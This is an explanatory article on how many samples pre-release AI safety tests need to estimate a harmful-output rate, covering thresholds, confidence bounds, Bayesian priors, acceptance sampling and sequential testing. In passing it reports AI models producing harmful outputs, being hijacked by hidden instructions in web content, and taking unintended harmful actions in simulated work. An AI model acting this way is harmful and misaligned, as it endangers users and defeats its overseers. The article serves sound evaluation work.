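# How many samples a pre-release safety test needs when it estimates a harmful-output rate

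## Harm rates, release thresholds and samples

Before a company releases an AI language model, it usually tests how often the model produces harmful outputs. Testers send the model a set of prompts, many of them requests for help with something dangerous or abusive, and a grader labels each response harmful or harmless. The grader may be a person, but is increasingly a second language model following written instructions. The company considers the share of harmful responses when deciding whether to release the model, and often publishes it in a safety report called a system card.

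A pre-release safety test is only a sample, because a widely used model will answer far more prompts than any tester can try. The share of harmful responses in the test will therefore differ by chance from the share the model would produce over an unlimited number of similar prompts. Collecting more responses tends to shrink this difference, but it takes more money and time, especially when experts have to grade them. The number needed depends on how the company wants to use the result.

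### What a harm rate belongs to

The harm rate, p, is the probability that one output is harmful, for a stated distribution of prompts and a stated rule for judging. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the observed rate depends on the model and also on how testers try to draw out harm, what kind of misuse they have in mind, and how they sample and score the responses. Changing any of these can change the rate even when the model is unchanged. In published measurements, such changes have shifted the rate by large margins.

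The choice of prompts can matter most to a measured harm rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), compares two kinds of measurement of the model GPT-5.4. One used "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the harassment category of that set, 21.0% of responses were unsafe. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, harassment appeared in 63.4 of every 100,000 responses, a rate about 330 times lower. Testers can't use that ratio to convert one figure into the other, because it varies a great deal between categories. Sexual content had a lower rate than harassment on the hard prompts (6.7%) but a higher rate in ordinary traffic (110.2 per 100,000). Both kinds of figure are legitimate harm rates, but they measure different things, so a limit chosen for one has no meaning for the other.

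The harm rate also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of responses were harmless, compared with 99.53% with the system prompt of the consumer site claude.ai. The harm rates were therefore 5.33% and 0.47%, so a developer with a limit of 1 in 100 would reject the first configuration and accept the second.

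Language models also pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. For one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts on which the label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. But full compliance with the harmful request was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, which Larsen suspects may reflect incoherent answers more than safer behaviour. The direction of that effect would have been hard to predict, which is a good reason to test at the setting users will get.

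The measured harm rate also depends on the grader. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 prompts in HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. A single judge model then labelled the same responses under 12 sets of instructions, which shared a definition of harm but differed in structure and wording. The measured harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3 and from 0.0% to 4.2% for MiniMax M2. Depending on the instructions, the same MiniMax M2 responses could therefore have a measured harm rate of zero or about four times a 1-in-100 limit. Zhang had no human labels to show which instructions were more accurate. Changing the judge model adds further disagreement, which varies by harm category. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm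 Categories* (2026) reports that several AI judges gave fairly similar results on violence, but in another category one judge marked most responses unsafe because they gave advice in regulated fields.

A harm rate is therefore defined only for a particular model, prompt distribution, sampling setting (including any system prompt) and grader. Below, p is the rate for one such combination.

### The threshold and the two errors

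The release threshold, written p*, is the highest harm rate at which the developer may release the model. It has to refer to the same prompts, setting and grader as p. The developer doesn't know p and must decide from a test result, so it can make two kinds of error. A false pass is releasing a model whose harm rate is above the threshold, and a false hold is keeping back a model whose harm rate is below it.

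The two errors are seldom equally serious. Kaur considers a regulator who regards an unsafe release as one hundred times worse than a needless delay; a developer of a harmless novelty app might consider the delay worse. The seriousness of each error affects what to do about the evidence but doesn't change the evidence itself. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes an automated release check for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, and its software keeps these two matters separate. An organisation that wants to take less risk changes the thresholds and leaves the statistical model alone. Without that separation, an organisation could adjust its statistics until they supported the decision it preferred.

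### Counting harmful outputs

A test output is one model response that the testers have generated and judged. (Statisticians would call it a trial.) Write n for the number of test outputs and k for the number that the grader labels harmful. The simplest model of the test assumes that every output has the same probability p of being harmful and that the outputs are independent, meaning that one harmful response makes the next no more or less likely to be harmful. Real tests often break the second assumption, for instance by including many paraphrases of one request, but it is the right place to start. Under it, k follows the binomial distribution:

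P(k harmful outputs) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n outputs are harmful. If p is exactly 1 in 100 and n is 400, the test will find four harmful outputs on average, but it will find exactly four only about 20% of the time. The probability that it finds none is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 1.8%.

The obvious estimate of p is the observed share, k/n. Its standard error measures how far that share typically lands from the true rate. A single output, scored 1 if harmful and 0 if not, has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent outputs divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error:

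√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a harm rate of p = 0.01 and a sample of n = 400 outputs, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, half the rate. Testers need four times as many outputs to halve that error.

The formula uses p, which is unknown, so testers substitute the observed share. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains the problems this causes. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies treating an average of many outcomes as roughly bell-shaped.) When k is 0, the observed share is 0 and the standard error is √(0 × 1/n) = 0, so the usual 95% interval, the share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, shrinks to a single point. Taken literally, a test of ten outputs with none harmful would prove that the model is never harmful. When k is just above zero, the interval can include negative rates, as it does with one, two or three harmful outputs out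 of 400. Published results show both kinds of problem. The Anthropic system card reports several scores of exactly 100% with no error bar, and one child-safety score of 99.90% (± 0.15%), a range that extends past 100%.

More generally, nominal 95% intervals of this type contain the true rate less often than they should. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, they did so only 92.5% of the time at n = 100. Those simulations drew true rates evenly from 0 to 1. The formula does worse in safety testing, where harm rates are usually low, because the approximation is least accurate near 0 and 1. If the true harm rate is 1 in 100 and n is 400, a binomial calculation shows that the interval contains the true rate about 91% of the time. Nearly all the misses come from tests that found one harmful output or none, so the formula's errors mostly make a model look safer than it is.

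### From a count to a probability about the rate

Exact confidence bounds and Bayesian calculations both avoid the interval's collapse to zero width when a test finds no harmful outputs. The Bayesian calculation also gives the probability that p exceeds p* given the test result, which is what the developer wants to know.

The calculation starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the harm rate that expresses what the developer believed before the test. Combining the prior with the test results gives the posterior, the distribution over the harm rate after the test. For a rate between 0 and 1 the convenient choice of prior is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ and whose mean is a/(a + b). Bayes' rule multiplies this density by the probability of the observed result, which is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The exponents simply add:

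prior Beta(a, b) → posterior Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

Each harmful output adds one to a, and each harmless output adds one to b, so the prior behaves like a small batch of imaginary earlier outputs. With a = b = 1, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand. This uniform prior is the default in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, and Bowyer and colleagues also use it.

If a developer with a threshold of 1 in 100 tests 400 outputs, as many as HarmBench has prompts, and finds none harmful, a uniform prior gives a Beta(1, 401) posterior for the harm rate p. Its density is 401(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰, and the area above any threshold p* is (1 − p*)⁴⁰¹. The probability that the harm rate exceeds 1 in 100 is therefore 0.99⁴⁰¹, or about 1.8%. This calculation needs no simulation. For statistical models without such a formula, a computer has to sample values of the rate from the posterior, but drawing more of these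 values adds no evidence beyond the 400 outputs.

This 1.8% is the probability that the rate is above 1 in 100, given a clean test. The earlier 1.8%, 0.99⁴⁰⁰, was the chance of a clean test if the rate is exactly 1 in 100. The two nearly agree because the prior is uniform, and with other priors they can differ greatly.

The uniform prior is rather pessimistic for this purpose, since it puts 99% of the probability on rates above 1 in 100 before the test begins. Williams and colleagues, who had categories of misbehaviour with zero counts, preferred the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which adds half an imaginary harmful output where the uniform prior adds a whole one. In the running example, switching to the Jeffreys prior lowers the probability that the rate exceeds the threshold from 1.8% to about 0.5%.

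*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) suggests building a prior from an older version of the same model. Suppose the older model produced 8 harmful outputs in 400 samples, and the developer adds those results at full weight to a uniform prior. After the new model's clean test, the posterior is Beta(9, 793), and the probability that the harmful-output rate exceeds 1 in 100 rises to about 59%. That conclusion is sensible if the two models are nearly the same, but not if the developer retrained the new one specifically to remove those failures. Because the choice of prior can determine the release decision, the developer should make it before seeing the results. The running example keeps the uniform prior, which has the advantage that it doesn't rely on data from other models.

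The running example gives a poor estimate of the harm rate. The central 95% of the posterior runs from about 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 109, which is too wide to be much use for forecasting the number of harmful outputs per day. But that range lies below the threshold of 1 in 100, so its width hardly matters for the release decision. If the threshold had been 1 in 1,000, the same 400 clean outputs would have left a 67% probability that the model exceeds it, even though the estimate would be just as precise. The n needed for a release decision therefore depends on the threshold, and can differ from the n needed for a good estimate of p.

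## What release decisions compare a harm rate with

The 1-in-100 threshold in the running example is only an illustration. Anthropic and OpenAI publish dozens of harm rates with each major model, but their 2026 system cards don't give a rate above which the company would have held the model back. Both companies compare the new model with earlier ones, check whether it has crossed a capability threshold, and then make an overall judgement. A test large enough to check a fixed limit may be too small for one of those purposes and larger than necessary for another.

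### The rates that companies publish

Some published rates come with a sample size, some with an error bar, and some with neither. The examples in the table come from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | Model | Result | Number tested | Error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, no system prompt | Fable 5.1 | 94.67% harmless | not stated | ± 0.73 points |
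| Harmful election requests | Opus 5 | 100% harmless | 300 prompts | none |
| Malicious coding requests | Opus 5 | 89.00% refused | 61 prompts, 10 runs each | none |
| Attacks hidden in web content, strongest safeguards on | Opus 5 | attacks succeeded in 0 of 129 scenarios | 10 attempts per scenario | none |
| Unintended harmful actions in simulated office work | GPT-6 Astra | 3.0% of outcomes | not stated | none |

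Anthropic gives an error bar for its broad test of harmful requests but not the number of outputs tested. If the ± figure is a 95% margin and the outputs are independent, the standard error formula implies about 3,600 outputs for Fable 5.1. Opus 5's result in the same table, 96.34% ± 0.16, implies about 53,000. Either Fable 5.1, the newer model, had a much smaller test or Anthropic calculated the two margins differently, and the published figures don't show which.

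A stated count can still leave the denominator unclear. The election test had 300 harmful and 300 benign prompts, and Anthropic reports that Opus 5 refused 0.17% of the benign ones. One refusal in 300 would be 0.33%. The figure fits one refusal in 600 responses, probably because Anthropic pooled runs with the model's extended thinking switched on and off. The perfect score on harmful requests may therefore mean no failures in 300 responses or none in 600. With a uniform prior, the probability that the harm rate exceeds 1 in 100 is 4.9% in one case and 0.2% in the other. (Two answers to the same prompt aren't independent, so the 0.2% is too optimistic.)

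Kaur looked for exact counts in nine public documents about leading models, dating from 2023 to May 2025. Only one reported outcome had both an exact numerator and denominator for a binary harm rate. None of the documents described how the outputs depended on one another, which a reader needs to know to judge the count's precision. Kaur calls the review preliminary.

The Opus 5 card does better in places. One test measured how often hidden instructions hijacked the model while it operated a computer. Anthropic reports that 0.54% of 2,800 attempts (about 15) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The percentage alone would not have shown this. Kaur proposes a reporting template that would make such detail routine. It includes exact counts, the number of responses per prompt, an estimate of clustering and an upper bound on the rate for each category of harm.

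OpenAI also gives confidence intervals or sample sizes for some tests but not others. It reports 95% confidence intervals for GPT-6 Astra's refusals of a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), and states that another test used 1,810 attacks. But it reports rates of harmful action in simulated office work only as percentages, several of which are 0.0%. A rate of 0.0% could mean no destructive actions in 100 tasks, which would be weak evidence of safety, or none in 10,000, which would be fairly strong evidence.

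### No worse than the previous model

A numeric limit requires the developer to determine whether one rate, p, is above p*. A rule that the new model must be no worse than the last one requires an estimate of the difference between two rates, both of which have sampling error, and this usually takes many more outputs. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With HarmBench's 400 prompts, the chance is about 19%. By contrast, around 300 outputs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from a model whose harm rate is 1%.

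The 2026 documents compare new models with earlier ones throughout. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarises the case for releasing GPT-6 Astra, repeatedly describes the model as safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For instance, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Comparisons are practical because the developer can run both models on the same prompts with the same grader, and the ranking can be informative even if the prompts don't resemble ordinary traffic.

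A test that finds no significant difference between two models hasn't shown that they are equally safe. If a developer releases a new model unless it is significantly worse than the old one, a smaller test makes the rule easier to pass, because it detects fewer regressions. In Anthropic's multi-turn child-safety test without a system prompt, Opus 5 behaved appropriately in 86% (± 4%) of conversations and the earlier Opus 4.8 in 89% (± 3%). Anthropic calls the two models' child-safety performance comparable. If the margins are 95% margins from independent samples, the new model could be anywhere from 2 points better to 8 points worse, a range that includes both no change and a substantial regression. A developer can avoid this problem by stating in advance how much worse the new model may be, then running enough tests to rule out a larger regression. Without such a limit, small, undetected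 regressions could also add up over several releases.

Anthropic doesn't automatically block a release because of a regression. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1's harm rate on the broad test was 5.33%, against 3.66% for Opus 5. The difference of 1.67 percentage points is more than twice the combined margin of error. With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 had the lower rate, 0.47% against 1.46% for Opus 5. A strict "no worse" rule would have blocked the release only if it were applied to the results without a system prompt.

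Anthropic released the model and explained the higher figure. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs, where the model often refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use. The system prompt also removed much of the problem. This last point is a reasonable defence for claude.ai, but a weaker one for customers who build on the model without that prompt. They rely on Anthropic's other safeguards, which the test left out.

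### Capability thresholds

The companies' most formal release rules concern what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, since superseded, allowed the company to deploy a model if the model's capabilities were far enough below a set threshold, or if they had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place. One current threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon.

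For a rule like this, testers need to know the best performance anyone could get from the model. An average over ordinary prompts is a poor guide to that, however many prompts they use. Testers therefore try several versions of the model, including "helpful-only" ones that lack the usual training to refuse. The capability assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) covered the scores of every version tested, including the highest.

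When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer often strengthens its safeguards and still releases it. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level of cybersecurity capability, and OpenAI released it with additional protections. Anthropic observes that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it matters less whether the model has crossed it. A more precise capability estimate then has little value, because the decision is the same either way. The developer has more reason to measure how often the safeguards fail, which is also a harm rate.

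Capability thresholds have proved hard to apply. Anthropic had set benchmark scores in advance below which it could easily conclude that a model fell short of the next level, and Opus 4.5 roughly reached them. Anthropic also relied on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom believed it could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher. The company expected to depend more on expert judgement in future. It rewrote its policy in February 2026 and, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*, acknowledged that it still found it difficult to determine when models cross the thresholds. A version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training later scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models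 and used simulated targets instead of people.

Google DeepMind's approach appears similar. Future AGI (2026), a software vendor, describes it as a framework built on "Critical Capability Levels" for areas such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Samadi, in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, lists the steps as early-warning tests, an assessment of the risk before and after safeguards, and a decision on whether to accept the remaining risk.

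### Overall judgement

In practice, harm rates are one input to a broader judgement. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub*, a public page of test results, describes them as "one part" of the company's decision making. The GPT-6 Astra card mentions a "safety bar" that the model's behaviour should meet, but OpenAI doesn't give a number for it.

A company that relies on judgement can consider things a single rate leaves out, such as how serious the failures were, but it can also play down an unwelcome result more easily. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, concluded that Anthropic had reported safety regressions under a reassuring headline, and found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The main difficulty for sample size is that outsiders cannot tell what result would have changed the company's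 decision. If no plausible rate would have changed it, extra test outputs were useful only for describing the model.

### What the rules on AI require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a limit. Measure 4.1 calls for "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", as worded in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Companies that sign the code set their own thresholds for each systemic risk they identify and explain how the thresholds guide their decisions.

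A measurable threshold can be based on a model's capabilities rather than a harm rate. For example, a company framework on the website of METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and defines risk tiers by the model's capabilities. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks but, according to Anthropic, leaves them flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures. A developer can therefore have a published framework but no figure from which to calculate a sample size.

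### The case for and against a numeric limit

A risk threshold is a direct limit on risk, such as a cap on how far a model may raise the probability of a given amount of damage. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions.

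Their worry about reliability applies less strongly to harm rates. Estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer to a stated set of prompts requires mostly prompts and a grader, whereas estimating the probability that it will contribute to a catastrophe requires assumptions about attackers, defences and consequences. But a harm rate is weak evidence of how much damage the answers would do, so a limit on it can't replace a judgement about risk.

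A developer that writes down a limit on the harm rate before testing can work out the necessary sample size, and can't quietly relax the standard after a disappointing result. Kaur recommends publishing the decision criteria in advance to prevent such changes. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses AI companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from older industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

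The comparison with those industries is limited because AI safety tests change so quickly. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a harm rate of 1.49% for Claude Fable 5 on claude.ai. In September it reported 0.46% for the same model, and it attributes such differences to routine updates to the evaluation. The figure without a system prompt didn't change. Under a fixed limit of 1 in 100, the model would have failed in July and passed in September. OpenAI has also moved to harder prompts as models neared perfect scores on its older tests. A single limit for every kind of harm wouldn't work either, because Anthropic grades each area of its multi-turn tests by different criteria and warns against comparing scores between areas.

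These are good objections to a universal limit that stays fixed for years, but they are much less persuasive when the developer sets a limit for one version of one test before running it and resets the limit when the test changes.

### Inferring a limit

If a company hasn't published a limit, anyone calculating a sample size has to infer one, and past releases can suggest a minimum. Anthropic released Opus 5 with a measured harm rate of 1.46% on claude.ai, so any limit it had in mind for that test was probably at least that high. A limit of 1% would be stricter than Anthropic's practice on this test. Only a decision to hold a model back could reveal how far above 1.46% the limit might have been.

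Another option is to use the previous model's rate on the same prompts as the limit. For the broad test without a system prompt, that would have given Fable 5.1 a limit of 3.66%. Testing against a fixed number is simpler than comparing two estimated rates, but it ignores the uncertainty in the older model's rate, which is small if that model was tested on a very large number of samples.

A developer can also start from the number of harmful outputs it would tolerate in use. If a model gives 10 million responses a day and the developer will accept 100 harmful ones, the limit is 1 in 100,000. The harassment rate in GPT-5.4's ordinary traffic would be more than 60 times this limit. To compare a test result with a limit set this way, the test prompts have to resemble real traffic.

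In Kaur's analysis, the loss ratio L, which is the loss from a false pass divided by the loss from a false hold, determines how strong the evidence must be once the developer has said which harm rates are acceptable. It doesn't determine the limit p* itself. A developer who is unsure of p* can check how much the choice matters. In the running example, halving the limit to 1 in 200 raises the probability that the model's harm rate exceeds it from 1.8% to 13%. If both limits seem defensible, the developer has a good reason to collect more outputs before deciding.

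## How many outputs a test against a fixed threshold needs

After choosing a threshold p*, a developer must decide which test results count as a pass. The simplest rule is to release the model only if none of the n test outputs is harmful. The n required then depends on how high a chance of passing an unsafe model the developer will accept.

### Passing only a clean test

If outputs are independent, a model with harm rate p gives n harmless outputs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls as p rises, so the unsafe models most likely to slip through are those just above the threshold. A developer that accepts a 5% chance of a false pass in that worst case needs

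(1 − p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms turns this into n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p*). For a threshold of 1%, the right-hand side is 2.996/0.01005, or 298.07, so the test needs 299 outputs. A threshold of 0.1% takes 2,995 outputs and one of 0.01% takes 29,956. When p* is small, ln(1 − p*) is almost exactly −p*, so a threshold ten times lower takes about ten times as many outputs.

Asking for more confidence adds far fewer outputs. Cutting the chance of a false pass from 5% to 1% raises the number needed for a 1% threshold from 299 to 459, an increase of about half.

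Many existing test sets are large enough for the 1% threshold. Of the eight public evaluation suites that Kaur examined, seven have at least the 299 prompts it requires. The largest has 2,100, fewer than the 2,995 needed for a 0.1% threshold. Both minimums assume independent outputs, so a test with many paraphrases of one request needs more prompts.

The 5% is the chance that a model just above the threshold passes. The share of passing models that are unsafe also depends on the harm rates of the models tested. Suppose half of them have a harm rate of 1% (treated here as just over the limit) and half have a rate of 0.1%. About 6% of the models that pass a 299-output test will then be unsafe. If nine in ten of the models tested have the 1% rate, about 38% of those that pass will be unsafe.

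### The upper bound after a clean test

The same equation can be solved for the rate instead of the sample size. After n clean outputs, the highest harm rate that would still have had a 5% chance of producing them is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is a 95% upper confidence bound. It is the zero-event case of a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 (*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression*, 2026). If a test finds k harmful outputs, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the harmful-output rate at which a test of the same size would find k or fewer 5% of the time. Statisticians call the method exact because it uses the binomial distribution instead of the bell-curve approximation, which fails near zero. The true rate is at or below the bound in at least 95% of tests, and often in somewhat more.

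In the running example of 400 clean outputs, the bound is 0.746%, so the model passes a test against a 1% threshold. If one of the 400 outputs had been harmful, the bound would have been 1.18%, and the model would have failed. For 400 clean outputs, the Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gives 0.744%, because that prior has almost the same effect as one more clean output.

For a clean test, the bound is approximately 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. This approximation is called the rule of three, and for 400 outputs it gives 0.75%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credited the rule to Hanley and recommended it to surgeons for samples larger than 30. Some surgeons were claiming complication rates of zero after a run of successful operations. The 3 applies to a one-sided 95% bound. The upper end of a two-sided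 95% interval leaves only 2.5% above it, so it lies at about 3.7/n, and a developer that uses that interval needs 368 clean outputs for a 1% threshold. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends the exact expression over the rule of three because the exact expression works at any significance level.

The usual interval's failure at a count of zero is also a problem in medicine. According to *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), clinical studies with no adverse events often reported no interval. Kaur points out that AI developers could publish an upper bound from the counts they already have. If none of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests, produces a harmful output, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

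An upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate, however. Drug regulators use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that were absent from trials and found only after a drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. Likewise, multiplying the 0.75% bound by 10 million responses a day gives 75,000 harmful responses a day, but that is the upper limit at 95% confidence, and the real number could be close to zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later decision calculations, and recommends using the full posterior there.

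A clean test can also be too reassuring, because the bound applies to a single output and a determined user can try many times. If the harm rate were 0.746%, the upper bound in the running example, 100 independent attempts would have a 53% chance of producing at least one harmful output.

For tasks with several steps, the risk from repeated attempts depends on how much progress the attacker loses after each failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider an AI agent that has to pass a series of milestones, such as the stages of setting up its own infrastructure. Testers start the agent at each milestone in turn and record whether it gets past. In one example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. The developer wants 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. The 40 failures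 support that claim for a campaign of up to 169 milestone attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

With four milestones and a full reset, a test needs about twice as many responses to allow for 16 times as many attempts. When the agent keeps its progress, the test needs about 16 times as many responses. Both results assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the testers' prepared starting point, and the test can't check this assumption.

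### Safe models that fail

The zero-failure rule limits the chance of passing an unsafe model but not the chance of holding back a safe one. A model with a harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, produces no harmful outputs in 299 with probability 0.999²⁹⁹, or 74%, so the rule holds back about a quarter of such models. A model at 0.5%, which is also safe by the developer's definition, fails 78% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model needs a harm rate of about 1 in 5,800, nearly 60 times lower than the threshold.

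Manufacturers have used acceptance sampling to deal with this problem for most of a century. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* traces its spread to the engineers Dodge and Romig and to the US military's testing of bullets in the Second World War. Firing every bullet would have left none to ship, so inspectors tested a random sample from each lot and used the result to accept or reject the whole lot. A sampling plan specifies the sample size and the number of defects allowed.

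A safe model is less likely to fail a test that allows some harmful outputs, but the test then needs a larger sample to keep the false-pass rate at 5%. The table gives the smallest sample sizes that achieve this rate for a 1% threshold.

| Harmful outputs allowed | Test outputs needed | Chance that a 1% model passes | Chance that a 0.5% model passes | Chance that a 0.1% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
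| 0 | 299 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

Increasing the test from 299 to 628 outputs does not change the protection against unsafe models. It only reduces false holds, from 26% to about 3% for a model with a harmful-output rate of 0.1%.

A model can produce one harmful output in 473 and still pass. A model with a 1% harm rate would produce between four and five on average, so finding only one is evidence that the rate is below 1%. Kaur makes the same point with a test of 520 prompts. When the choice is between a harm rate and half that rate, a single harmful output in that test favours the lower rate as long as the higher one is above about 0.27%. This reasoning concerns only the rate, so a developer may still refuse to release a model because of how bad one output was.

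Manufacturers' usual error rates may not suit AI developers. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the standard is a 5% chance of rejecting a good lot and a 10% chance of accepting a bad one, which protects the producer more than the customer. A developer that considers a false pass much worse than a false hold, and so has a high loss ratio L, would want the false pass to have the smaller error rate.

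### Distance from the threshold

No plan in the table works well for a model with a harmful-output rate of 0.5%. The model is safe, but a few hundred outputs are too few to distinguish it from a model at 1%. The distance between the true rate and the threshold often affects n more than anything the developer chooses.

To see why, imagine a pass mark somewhere between the safe rate p and the threshold p*. A model at the threshold will score below the mark only 5% of the time if the mark is 1.645 standard errors below p*. A model at the safe rate will score above it only 5% of the time if the mark is also 1.645 standard errors above p. The gap between the two rates has to hold both margins, and the margins shrink with the square root of n. Solving for n gives

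n ≈ [1.645 × (√(p*(1 − p*)) + √(p(1 − p))) / (p* − p)]²

Halving the gap between p and p* takes roughly four times as many outputs, because the gap is squared in the denominator. With p* at 1% and p at 0.5%, the formula gives about 3,100 outputs, and an exact binomial calculation gives about 3,140, of which up to 22 may be harmful. Testing a model at 0.8% takes about 24,000 outputs, and testing one at 0.9% takes about 102,000. The formula relies on the bell curve, so it is less accurate when the pass mark is only a few harmful outputs. For a model at 0.1%, it gives 574 outputs, while the exact answer is the 628 in the table.

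A developer therefore has to choose two rates before it can calculate n. One is the threshold, and the other is a lower rate at which it wants a model to pass nearly always. The lower rate could come from the previous model's results or from a small pilot test. If the new model's true rate is 0.9%, a test of reasonable size will probably fail it, and the developer can either accept the failure or run a very large test. Accepting the failure is often sensible, since holding back a model so close to the threshold to improve it first loses little safety or convenience.

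Comparing two models takes more outputs than testing one against a fixed threshold. Kaur's figure for detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% is about 3,700 prompts per model, or 7,400 in total. With the same error rates (5% for wrongly declaring an improvement and 20% for missing a real one), a test of one model against a fixed 1% threshold needs about 1,940 outputs. The comparison needs roughly four times as many because both rates have sampling error, which about doubles the number needed per model, and there are two models to test.

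### Testing one output at a time

All these plans fix n in advance, which can waste effort. A model that produces ten harmful outputs in its first 50 has clearly failed a 1% threshold, so the remaining tests are unnecessary. The sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945) set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, reviews the evidence after every observation and stops once it is strong enough either way.

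The tester begins by naming two rates to tell apart, here 1% and 0.1%, and then keeps a running score. A harmless output is slightly more likely from the safer model (99.9% against 99%), so it adds a little to the score:

ln(0.999/0.99) = 0.00905

The score is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the whole sequence of results is at a harmful-output rate of 0.1% than at 1%. A harmful output is ten times as likely at the 1% rate, so each one lowers the score by ln 10, or about 2.303.

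Testing continues until the score reaches one of two boundaries. If α is the acceptable chance of a false pass and β that of a false hold, the model passes when the score rises to ln((1 − β)/α) and is held when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). With α and β both set to 5%, the boundaries are +2.944 and −2.944.

A model that never produces a harmful output passes after 2.944/0.00905 outputs, which rounds up to 326. Each harmful output offsets about 254 clean ones, so a model with one harmful output needs 580 clean outputs to pass. A model fails if two of its first 185 outputs are harmful.

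The 326 outputs are slightly more than the 299 required by the zero-failure rule, because the sequential test gives a model more than one way to pass. A model with a 1% harmful-output rate has a 3.8% chance of producing 326 clean outputs in a row, and most of the remaining error allowance covers the chance that it passes later, after one or more harmful outputs.

A model with a harmful-output rate of 0.1% has a 72% chance of finishing at exactly 326 outputs, though some tests run much longer. Wald's approximation gives an average length of about 390, while an exact calculation gives about 415. The two differ because the approximation treats the score as landing exactly on a boundary, whereas a harmful output usually carries it well past the lower boundary. For the same reason, the real error rates are 5.1% for false passes and 2.3% for false holds, rather than the nominal 5%. The fixed plan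 with nearly the same error rates takes 628 outputs, so the sequential test needs about a third fewer on average when the model is safe.

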